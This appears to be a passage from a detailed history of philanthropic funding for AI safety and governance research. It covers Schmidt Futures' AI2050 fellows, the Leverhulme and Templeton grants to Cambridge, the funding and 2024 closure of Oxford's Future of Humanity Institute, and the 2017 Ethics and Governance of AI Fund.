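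Other funders reacted within days. Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports work on AI risk, announced emergency funding on 13 November, and Open Philanthropy called for applications on the 16th, according to the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community and had either never received their money or wanted to return it. It had not decided how to treat those who wanted to return money. Replacing a returned grant would in effect have meant using Moskovitz's money to compensate FTX's creditors.

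Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a temporary pause on most longtermist funding, with exceptions for urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet its standard. Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and assess FTX's grantees alongside everyone else, but it did not promise to replace all the funding they had lost. The collapse therefore also affected researchers who had never taken money from FTX, because they had to wait while Open Philanthropy reconsidered what it would fund, and they faced more competition when funding resumed.

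## Schmidt Futures

In February 2022, the month the FTX Future Fund opened, Eric and Wendy Schmidt promised $125 million over five years for research on AI. Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google, and most of his fortune came from its shares, so the money did not depend on Open Philanthropy or the price of a cryptocurrency. He was also well known in Washington. This made him an unusually promising donor for researchers who wanted to study treaties on advanced AI, but very little of the money went to work of that kind.

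### A company instead of a foundation

The Schmidts gave through Schmidt Futures, which they founded in 2017. The Washington Times (2022) reported that it was legally a limited liability company called the Future Action Network. An American private foundation must pay out about 5 per cent of its assets each year, stay out of election campaigns and list its grants in its tax filings. A company has none of these duties and can buy shares in a startup as easily as make a gift. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what Schmidt Futures and its recipients disclose, which might not include a small grant to a governance researcher.

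Schmidt Futures looked for talented people more than for neglected subjects. In 2019 it committed $1 billion to scholarships, mentoring and other help for gifted young people, according to EA Forum's *Schmidt Futures*. It also supported a few groups linked to effective altruism, including the forecasting site Metaculus and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on innovation policy. Both did some work on AI, along with many other subjects.

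More of Schmidt Futures' AI money went to scientists who wanted to use the technology. One programme offered $148 million to help postdoctoral researchers apply AI in science and engineering, according to UC San Diego, one of the partners. Another supported projects on the human brain, climate science and chemistry. Of the programmes Schmidt Futures announced before 2023, only AI2050, a $125 million programme, clearly covered both AI policy and long-run risk.

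### AI2050 and its hard problems

AI2050 grew partly out of *The Age of AI*, a book Schmidt wrote with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher. Schmidt chaired the programme with James Manyika, who had advised Schmidt Futures without pay since 2019. NBC San Diego noted that Manyika was also Google's new head of technology and society.

Schmidt Futures started by imagining that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely good for society, then asked what problems people had solved along the way. Research on catastrophic risk often starts with a disaster and traces the steps that lead to it, as Seth Baum did with his fault trees. In principle the two approaches should overlap, because a society that is flourishing in 2050 has avoided a catastrophe. But it has presumably also cured diseases and found new kinds of work for people, so the programme has to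 cover many subjects besides catastrophic risk.

Manyika (2023), in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, set out ten problems in four groups.

| Group | Problems to solve |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | The scientific limits of current AI; its reliability and security; control and alignment of increasingly powerful systems |
| Impact | Humanity's greatest challenges, such as health and climate; the economic effects of AI; wider access to it |
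| Responsibility | Responsible research and deployment; competition and cooperation between countries and companies |
| Co-evolution | Institutions that can keep up with AI; what it means to be human |

"Solving" a problem could mean just making enough progress to stay well ahead of it while AI kept changing. That is a sensible standard for governance, because a rule that works for one generation of systems may not work for the next.

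Manyika's examples under competition and cooperation included the governance of the most capable systems, verifiable AI treaties, races that sacrifice safety, and the stable governance of artificial general intelligence as it emerges. A GovAI researcher could have written the same list. However, these examples come from a version he updated in June 2023, when such worries were much more common than at the launch. The original list may have included fewer of them.

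### The first twenty fellows

AI2050 gave its awards to individual researchers. Schmidt Futures named the first five senior fellows on the day it launched the programme. It added 15 early-career fellows on 8 November 2022, three days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Each early-career fellow could receive up to $300,000 over two years, and Schmidt Futures set aside up to $4 million for the group (Schmidt Futures, 2022).

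Researchers could not apply to the programme because it chooses fellows through closed nominations, according to Schmidt Sciences, the charity that now runs it. This spared them the weeks that hundreds of applicants had spent on unsuccessful proposals to the Future of Life Institute and the FTX Future Fund, but it excluded governance researchers whom no nominator knew. The format also suited professors better than think tanks. All but one of the early-career fellows worked at universities, and the other worked at a national physics laboratory.

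Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists all 20 fellows, and their individual profiles show which hard problem the programme assigned to each. The table lists nine whose work was fairly close to policy or safety.

| Fellow | Label | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Baobao Zhang, Syracuse | Governance | A public assembly on high-risk AI |
| John Zerilli, Edinburgh | Governance | Data, democracy and the rule of law |
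| John Tasioulas, Oxford | Meaning | New human rights for the age of AI |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Capabilities | Interpretable and provably safe general-purpose AI |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | Alignment | AI that can manage uncertainty about its rewards |
| Karina Vold, Toronto | Alignment | Use of AI to help people learn and make discoveries |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Assurance | Large "foundation models" |
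| Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | Assurance | AI that works well in a wide range of conditions |
| Sina Fazelpour, Northeastern | Assurance | AI tools that work alongside human experts |

At least two of the 20 fellows therefore worked on governance. Zhang, a political scientist, planned to bring together 40 randomly chosen members of the American public to learn about high-risk AI systems and discuss how to govern them. Schmidt Sciences' *Baobao Zhang* suggests that the method could later make other AI policy better fit the public's priorities. "High-risk" in AI regulation usually covers systems such as software that screens job applicants, so her assembly may not have discussed catastrophic risk. Zerilli's project, according to Schmidt Sciences' *John Zerilli*, was about how the mass use of data affects ideas such as legitimacy, rights and procedural justice, which is a serious subject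 but belongs with near-term harms.

The labels are a poor guide to who worked on catastrophic risk. Schmidt Sciences' *Karina Vold* lists her project under alignment, although it was about human learning. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* lists his under capabilities, but he has written a good deal about the danger of losing control of advanced AI, and he planned to build systems out of parts whose behaviour researchers could check mathematically. Hadfield-Menell's label does fit. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he wanted AI systems to stay uncertain about what people value and to adjust that uncertainty as they gained more power over the world. Russell and Hadfield-Menell both worked on technical questions, so the first cohort probably included nobody whose project was the governance of transformative AI.

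Two senior fellows worked on policy in a broader sense. John Tasioulas proposed guidelines for developers and new human rights (Schmidt Sciences, *John Tasioulas*). Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, planned to study when AI replaces workers and when it makes them more productive, and to use the results to make recommendations for business and policy.

The sums can only be estimated. Zhang could receive up to $200,000, according to the Maxwell School's *Baobao Zhang Joins First Cohort of AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, and Zerilli up to $300,000, for a governance total of at most $500,000. Schmidt Futures allocated up to $7 million for the seven senior fellows of 2023, an average of up to $1 million each. If the first five senior fellows also got about that much, the 2022 awards totalled roughly $9 million, and the two governance awards made up 6 per cent. Counting the awards to Tasioulas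 and Brynjolfsson as governance would raise the governance total to $2.5 million, or 28 per cent, nearly all of it for work on human rights and jobs.

The Schmidts' five-year commitment averages $25 million a year, far more than $9 million. The difference may have gone to later cohorts, to running the programme or to other awards. The $125 million total is a bad measure of what researchers had received by the end of 2022, and a worse measure of safety funding. The EA Forum page describes AI2050 as a programme for "AI safety researchers", but counting all $125 million as safety funding would more than double McAleese's total for funders other than Open Philanthropy.

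The programme was financially independent of Open Philanthropy, but some of its people were already in the field. Raghunathan had held an Open Philanthropy fellowship, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*, and Russell led CHAI, one of the groups that Founders Pledge recommended in 2019. The 2023 fellows included Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China and technology. If the Schmidts had chosen them a year earlier, AI2050 would look much more like a funder of research on catastrophic risk and its governance.

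### Schmidt's work on national competitiveness

Schmidt spent three years on AI policy before he launched AI2050, but he focused on a different question. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired until it finished in 2021. The commission was publicly funded, so it doesn't count as philanthropy, but it shows what he thought the government most needed to hear.

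The commission's final report warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. The commissioners wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted more skilled immigrants and a stronger American chip industry. These proposals would mostly make AI advance faster, at least in the United States.

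The commission did deal with one route to catastrophe. It urged the government to state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Muehlhauser's extreme example had also involved nuclear command, so here the commission and Open Philanthropy shared a concern. Jason Matheny also linked the two, as he sat on the commission while running CSET with Open Philanthropy's money.

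But the commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted anyone could verify compliance. They gave much less attention to what the government should do if an American company built a system that nobody could control, or if the race they described led developers to skip safety tests. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought officials already cared too much about technological superiority, and the commission gave them more reasons to care about it.

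Schmidt continued the work with his own money. In October 2021 he and his wife set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit meant to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI and other technologies changed its security, economy and society. Two months later they established a programme at Yale on AI, emerging technologies and national power. The non-profit's first large report, in September 2022, described the years from 2025 to 2030 as decisive in the contest with China. Its chapter on AI governance was mostly about how American regulators could manage the uses of AI without holding back innovation. The report contained little on catastrophic risk or agreements to slow a race.

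Manyika's list treats a careless race as a problem, while the competitiveness work is about winning the race. The two are compatible if the leading country has enough room to be careful. Muehlhauser's worry about strict regulation in America and Europe rested on a similar idea. The argument is weaker if the leader never feels far enough ahead to slow down. A funder interested in both possibilities would have paid someone to find out how large a lead has to be before the leader becomes more cautious. Neither the commission nor the Special Competitive Studies Project made that a main question.

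### Criticism of Schmidt's influence in 2022

A month after AI2050 began, Politico reported on Schmidt's links to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Winters (2022) summarised the findings in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the office, where he later became chief of staff, and had similar arrangements for other staff. Winters objected that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies and already had a great deal of influence over American AI policy. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway* added that White House watchdogs had flagged the payments as potentially unethical.

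In December Politico reported that Schmidt was helping to pay more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration. The money went through a Federation of American Scientists programme that placed outside experts in government for short periods. The FTX Future Fund had also backed the federation, which is a think tank. Senator Charles Grassley cited both of Politico's reports in a letter the following month to Prabhakar, the director of the science office (Grassley 2023).

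Schmidt Futures and the federation replied that no single funder provided more than 30 per cent of the programme's money, InfluenceWatch reports. Other donors must therefore have supplied at least 70 per cent, so the Washington Times, among others, exaggerated when it wrote that Schmidt Futures covered the salaries. But Schmidt Futures could still have been the largest donor, and officials knew it was contributing. In one email that Politico obtained, a member of the science office's staff wrote that the Department of Energy had secured Schmidt Futures as a source of funding.

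The reply also didn't address the conflict of interest. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* points out that Schmidt invested in AI, biotechnology and advanced networks while he called for public spending that could benefit such companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz had a similar conflict through their shares in Anthropic, though the two dozen officials were closer to decisions than most of the researchers those men supported. Schmidt's money would therefore only partly have helped a governance group that wanted to look less dependent on Open Philanthropy. It would have shown that a second billionaire was interested, but would not have reassured a politician who feared the technology industry was writing its own rules.

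### Schmidt Sciences since 2024

Schmidt Sciences, which grew out of the scientific work of Schmidt Futures, has concentrated on technical safety. It began with 27 projects on how to test and evaluate large models, announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). It has also supported the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety research and announced that it had joined the Alignment Project, an international research fund. Its next call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), was again for technical research on the risks of the most advanced systems, and offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones.

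## Leverhulme, Templeton and the university centres

Nearly everyone who won an AI2050 award in 2022 worked at a university. By then, older and more conventional funders had been paying universities to think about the long-run effects of technology for more than a decade. Their largest grant for work on AI came in December 2015, when the Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million (about $15 million) for a new centre. This was about 50% more than Elon Musk had pledged to the Future of Life Institute that January. The Trust is a British charity that funds academic research with money from the soap manufacturer William Lever.

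### The competition that Cambridge won

The Leverhulme Trust opened a competition for research centres in December 2014, offering each winner up to £10 million over ten years. *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) says the Trust wanted "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" about a subject important to society and expected each centre to draw on several disciplines. The Trust also mentioned its reputation for backing curiosity-driven, somewhat riskier research. These terms suited scholars of advanced AI much better than the FTX Future Fund's later preference for prototypes and action.

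Each university could lead only one bid, so a university with several proposals had to choose among them first. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a research officer describes how one university chose. The officer gave academics about six weeks to submit a three-page outline, and ten groups did. A panel from across the faculties then had to compare ideas that had little in common and reject nine of them. The officer complains that the Trust wanted a centre unlike any other in the world, yet also a realistic one. If Cambridge ran a similar contest, supporters of the AI centre had to convince colleagues from other fields before the Trust saw their proposal.

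CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) traces the idea for the centre to CSER itself and CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. Huw Price, a philosophy professor who had co-founded CSER, became director of the new Leverhulme Centre, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, as his deputy. Nick Bostrom led the branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. The one-bid limit applied only to the lead university, so FHI could join as Cambridge's partner without first winning a contest at Oxford.

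The Trust chose three centres besides the one on AI, covering forensic science at Dundee, the design of new materials at Liverpool and climate change at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). It awarded £110 million in total that year, of which the AI centre could receive up to 9 per cent. At least one established charity was therefore willing to give research on the long-run effects of AI as much money as research on climate change.

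### How much went to AI risk

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, told readers interested in AI safety that the centre would have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core". He was CSER's executive director and had worked on the proposal. In the official press release, he said that the centre would place the risks of high-level AI in a broader context, including different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second allows many projects that have little to do with catastrophe.

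The near-term work included research on lethal autonomous weapons. The long-term work was about the philosophical and practical questions people would face if machines became more intelligent than humans later this century. According to the press release, the work would cover "both short and long term", but the Trust's own summary mentioned only AI's long-term effects.

Sebastian Farquhar's figures give a rough idea of the balance. He put the centre's spending on work relevant to AI safety at $50,000 in 2016 and forecast $500,000 for 2017. He counted research on policy and on value alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want).

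The grant averages $1.5 million a year over ten years, so by Farquhar's forecast a third of the 2017 money went to relevant work. The share may have been higher, because most of the researchers were not due to start until April. If the centre spent at its full rate from then until December, it spent about $1.1 million that year, and the relevant share was 44 per cent. Either figure could be well off. Farquhar, writing for AI Impacts, called his 2017 numbers "a very loose guess" and had not asked the centres how fast they could hire.

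At $500,000 a year, the centre would have spent about $2.9 million on such work between April 2017 and the end of 2022. Its spending on governance was probably well below that, because value alignment is largely a technical and philosophical problem. By comparison, Musk's two grant rounds gave about $3.0 million to governance and strategy on the broad definition. Farquhar classed the centre's work as AI ethics, so his total for AI strategy excludes it. Including it would raise strategy's share of his 2017 forecast from 20 to 25 per cent.

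Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to pay for about ten postdoctoral posts across the participating universities, or £100,000 a year for each post if it also covered the centre's other costs. The grant's length may have mattered as much as its size. It ran for ten years, while Musk's grants ran for three at most. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the longer funding would let talented people plan a lasting career in the subject. A young political scientist choosing between AI governance and a conventional topic would have had good reason to care about that.

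### CSER's mixture of donors

CSER, where the proposal had begun, had a harder start. It was founded in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. It then grew to fourteen full-time staff working on biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

CSER had many funders. Its *Fundraising Success* lists the Isaac Newton Trust, the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, none of which was a usual funder of the field. It also lists the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of the money from the last two came from Jaan Tallinn, so one of CSER's own founders supplied part of its income. The Grantham Foundation's name suggests that its gift was for environmental risks,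 and the other donors may not have given with AI in mind either.

CSER also won two grants from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, founded by the investor John Templeton. The first funded a project called *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. The foundation's summary of the same title promised scientific papers, practical advice on reducing such risks and a larger community working on them. The researchers hoped to make it much less likely that technological progress would one day kill everyone.

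A large charity funded this work despite the blunt language about extinction. The foundation notes that opinions on the page are not necessarily its own, so the wording doesn't prove that its trustees shared the worry. But the grant suggests that a proposal could mention human extinction openly and still get money from outside effective altruism.

The second project, "A Science of Global Risk", treated the first as a successful pilot. It is one of the few clear cases of a conventional funder returning to pay for more research on catastrophic risk. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gives pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI as examples of what the researchers would study. They argued that specialists usually look at one danger at a time, even though the dangers will overlap. The plans in the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* included two books, a series of reports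 and policy proposals that CSER would develop with others.

Policy was therefore a large part of the second grant, but AI was only one of several subjects. The researchers' example was also misuse by people, which is a different problem from losing control of an advanced system. Counting either Templeton grant as money for governing transformative AI would be a mistake, though both probably paid for some work on it.

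### FHI's income before and after 2017

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur whose interest in the future led him to give Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts how Bostrom, who had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy, heard about the plans and argued for his own subject to the university's fundraisers. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years, through what became the Oxford Martin School.

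Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives the main sums that followed. He was one of the first researchers Bostrom hired.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin, an insurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76m |
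| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

The first four rows add up to about £4.2 million. Sandberg says that the school supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, and Amlin and private donors 20 per cent each, which matches these rows. But the rows leave out an early EU-funded project and the $1.8 million (about £1.2 million) that FHI researchers won in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. That award included money for the centre FHI shared with Cambridge. Adding the whole award would cut the school's share to just under half.

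The school's money mattered most before the field had any large donors. In 2014 FHI accounted for all of the $0.8 million that Farquhar counted as spending on AI strategy. If FHI's mix of funding that year was roughly the same as over the whole period, Martin's gift to a university paid for more than half of the world's AI strategy research.

This income often required researchers to do other work. The European project was about the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. The researchers did what it required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg acknowledges that a fair number may have served mainly to satisfy grants.

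Amlin wanted help with a risk to insurers. They all relied on the same few models of catastrophes such as hurricanes, so an error in one model could hurt many companies at once, much as shared mistakes had hurt banks in 2008. FHI worked on the risk for several years and produced a scoring system in 2015. Sandberg thought the research was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, and another Oxford institute later took it over. Amlin's £0.9 million is therefore weak evidence of whether insurers would have paid for research on AI.

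Even the school's programme on future technology led partly to research on near-term questions. Its best-known result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation. Oxford continued that work in separate programmes on employment.

FHI's income grew after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and its new supporters included the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy's two grants totalled £14.9 million, about three and a half times the £4.2 million from the earlier sources. The grants had few restrictions, so the researchers could finally choose their subjects by importance. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 and started the governance programme that became FHI's largest team. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at more than $20 million by July 2022.

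### Why conventional funders agreed

The Leverhulme bid was well suited to a cautious funder. Price and his partners were established academics backed by four well-known universities, and their proposal was broad enough to interest philosophers, computer scientists and experts on drones. A small independent group working only on treaties for superintelligent machines would have had none of these advantages, and it could not have entered the competition without a university to lead the bid.

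A centre did not always need a professor with a big reputation to get funding. Bostrom had no such reputation in 2005, and FHI lacked nearly all of what Sandberg says academic funders usually look for: high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear home in one discipline. James Martin could fund it anyway because the money was his own. He believed that this would be a "make or break century", and he spoke up for FHI when he visited Oxford.

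Martin and the Leverhulme Trust had both decided to fund unusual questions before they chose anyone to answer them. That decision seems to have mattered more than the applicants' titles, though a title surely helped when a committee was choosing. The university also mattered in both cases. Martin gave his money to Oxford, and Bostrom could ask for some of it because he already worked there.

The grants were framed broadly, which made it harder to direct the money to governance research. At Cambridge, the Leverhulme money had to cover other questions about AI as well as AI risk, and the Templeton money had to cover other risks too. The breadth also gave the field some protection from sceptics, because a trustee who doubted that superintelligence was possible could still approve a centre that studied autonomous weapons.

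### Bids that failed

All of these cases won funding, so they are weak evidence about what conventional funders wanted. A proper test would compare them with similar proposals that were rejected, but rejected bids for research on advanced AI are rarely public.

The contest that Fundermental describes shows how hard any rejection would be to interpret. Nine out of ten proposals were rejected at the first stage, before the funder had seen them, although the applicants had worked hard on good ideas. If a university had turned down a centre on AI governance in 2015, it might have preferred a centre on cancer, so the rejection would not show that the Leverhulme Trust was hostile to the subject.

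CSER had a base at Cambridge, a leading philosopher, a famous astronomer and a wealthy co-founder, but it still took about three years to get its first postdoctoral researchers to work. Some of that may have been ordinary university delay, but the delay suggests that professors and a respectable host were not enough to bring in money quickly.

FHI had a similar experience before its book made it famous. Sandberg quotes a commenter from those years who explained that the institute lacked private donors and had to chase academic grants, which forced it to do less relevant work. The commenter worried that donors would then hold the irrelevant papers against FHI. So people who studied the far future could get conventional funding if they were willing to spend part of their time on something else.

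### The closure of FHI

FHI's later difficulties had little to do with finding donors. During the Covid pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a forecasting project to cover the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the expansion never happened because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant. One obstacle was that Kulveit would have spent the money on software engineers from outside Oxford.

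Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million also went unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI and had little capacity to handle its hiring. In one case, the faculty and FHI exchanged 308 emails before FHI could use a small grant that the university had already approved.

The hiring rules caused particular trouble for a subject like AI governance, which needs lawyers and political scientists as well as philosophers. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. He concludes that long-term, flexible funding is worth more than a very large sum. FHI's own accounts show that its biggest grant did much less than it could have, which supports his conclusion.

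In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, though it later allowed some exceptions. Dafoe's governance team left the following year and became the independent GovAI, partly to escape the restrictions. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk from a peak of about 40 staff to its 2017 size. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

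In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed the freezes were meant to hold FHI back. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the philosophers wanted papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world.

The university said much less. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". It also recognised FHI's contribution to an emerging field. According to Bostrom, the reason the university gave was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

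In January 2023 Bostrom had published and apologised for an offensive email about race he had sent in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom asked whether the email had influenced the closure and says the university told him it had not. Oxford has not disputed his account.

Some of FHI's own people thought it was partly to blame. Sandberg admits that it did not invest enough in its relationship with the faculty, and that its messages to other parts of the university sometimes went badly wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote to Bostrom, criticising him for delegating poorly and putting his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI before he ran CSER, also said that it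 had suffered badly for being uncooperative. FHI once asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and Oxford reacted badly.

The university's explanation is easier to believe for the years around 2019, when FHI was large and growing, than for 2024, when few staff were left. But by then the faculty may not have wanted to repair a relationship that had gone wrong years earlier. The Global Priorities Institute is some evidence that the faculty was not hostile to the subject in general, since it also studied very large questions and was still running under the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024. He describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

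The closure probably did less harm to governance research than it would have five years earlier, because GovAI had already left. Other funders could give to GovAI without going through a faculty.

### The Cambridge centres up to 2026

CSER has become part of a larger Cambridge institute for technology and the humanities. It came to depend more on the field's own donors for at least one important post. The Future of Life Institute funded CSER's next director for five years, according to *University of Cambridge*, its $1 million grant recommendation to CSER. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023, so the money should last until mid-2028. CSER said it could not have recruited him without this support.

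The Leverhulme money should run out sooner, in late 2026 or early 2027, since it lasts ten years and the centre planned for its executive director to start in October 2016 and most of its researchers in April 2017. In 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped to find longer-lasting support before then. The Trust has continued the competition, and Research Professional News reported that the fourth round again offered up to £10 million over ten years for research on any subject. But if the Trust still expects a centre to be unlike any other in the world, Cambridge will find it hard to win again with the same idea.

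## Mainstream foundations and near-term harms

The Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid universities to study the far future. Most other large foundations interested in AI funded work on systems already in use. In January 2017 a group of donors started a fund worth about two and a half times what Sebastian Farquhar expected the whole AI safety field to spend that year. Only about 1 per cent of its grants clearly went to a group that worked on transformative AI.

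### The 2017 fund

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund opened on 10 January 2017 with $27 million in pledges. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's grantmaking and investment firm, pledged $10 million each, GeekWire reported. The Knight Foundation, best known for supporting journalism, added $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta pledged $1 million each. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) counts $26 million and leaves out Pallotta, so his share may never have arrived.

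The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, hosted the project later called the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The Miami Foundation, a local charity, managed its money. The founders wanted to apply the humanities and social sciences to the development of AI, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The initiative's aim was for people to develop and use AI in ways that "vindicate social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice".

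Some of the press expected something more dramatic than the founders' own account. Inverse's *LinkedIn's Co-Founder Wants to Stop Bad A.I. From Taking Over* described the fund's aim as making sure that machines don't take over. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* introduced the subject with the songs and news stories that software recommends, the loans people qualify for and the way their cars drive.

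The first round gave $7.6 million to nine organisations, $5.9 million of it to the two hosts. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles as the three areas of work. All three had been in the news while the donors were planning the fund. As Etulain and colleagues recall, 2016 was the year of the Brexit vote and an American election full of misinformation. That same year, the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software used by law enforcement, and a car driving on autopilot was in a fatal crash for the first time.

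### Who got the money

By 2022 the fund had given $23.3 million to 39 grantees, or about $4.7 million a year. That is more than twice Farquhar's forecast of $2.14 million for all AI strategy research in 2017. Mainstream donors were probably the larger source of money for AI governance, broadly defined, for the two years before Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET.

| Route | Awards | Total | Share |
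|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants to the two hosts | 5 | $14.48m | 62% |
| Grants found through the director's and hosts' contacts | 29 | $8.09m | 35% |
| Open call on AI and the news, 2019 | 7 | $0.75m | 3% |

The figures come from Etulain and colleagues, who describe a "Silicon Valley mindset" of quick decisions with little formal process. Four of the eight principals the Knight Foundation initially named worked at the host institutions, which then received most of the money. The only open call was about journalism, so a researcher from elsewhere who wanted to study treaties on advanced AI needed a personal contact. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors later created a similar difficulty.

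These are some of the larger grants outside the two hosts, along with others whose subjects came closer to transformative AI.

| Grantee | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Markup | A new newsroom that investigates technology | $750,000 |
| Shorenstein Center, Harvard | Media manipulation | $700,000 |
| AI Now, New York University | A method for assessing algorithms that public agencies use | $662,000 |
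| American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts | A campaign against face surveillance | $500,000 |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Governance of emerging technologies, including fairness and the law | $365,000 |
| Programme on law and armed conflict, Harvard Law School | AI and the law of war | $280,685 |
| Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | Algorithms whose reasoning people can interpret | $252,291 |
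| GovAI | Surveys of expert and public opinion on AI | $250,000 |
| New America | Chinese policy on AI and the internet | $250,000 |
| Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard | Oversight of emerging technologies | $120,000 |

The donors could see results from some of these grants. The ACLU hired a lawyer with its grant and helped to win bans on face surveillance in eight Massachusetts cities and towns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with a $235,000 grant, was part of the campaign for a New York law that requires the police to publish how they use surveillance technology. In all, ten of the 39 grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice. The evaluators relied heavily on the grantees' own reports and interviews, so the fund may have caused fewer changes than this. They also thought that some grantees had influenced technology companies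 but were unable to say so.

### Whether long-run risk was in scope

The founders did not rule out research on catastrophic risk. The Knight Foundation said it wanted "ethical AI in the public interest", which could easily include keeping much more capable systems under human control. Hoffman had been one of OpenAI's first donors in 2015, so he must have heard the argument for long-run work. The grantees' publications include a book chapter on AI as a holder of moral rights, a topic that goes beyond present-day systems such as loan software.

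But very little of the money went to research on governing transformative AI. GovAI received $250,000, or 1.1 per cent of the total, to study what AI experts believed and forecast and to survey the public. This work is useful for judging how soon governments might have to act. Including the grants on the law of war, interpretable algorithms, Chinese policy and oversight of emerging technologies raises the amount to $1.15 million, or 5 per cent of the total.

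Most of that wider group would fail a strict test. The Cambridge workshops, for example, covered what European data protection law requires of algorithms. But the same test would exclude much of CSET's work, which had much in common with New America's project. That project translated and analysed Chinese documents on technology policy, and its researchers testified to Congress.

The hosts' $14.5 million is harder to classify. Much of it clearly funded other things, such as art exhibitions, training for state attorneys general and an online game about whom a driverless car should save in a crash. Berkman Klein also advised an expert group at the OECD, and 42 countries adopted the OECD's AI principles. Such international agreements might one day help with more dangerous systems, though that was not the main purpose of this one.

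### Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett

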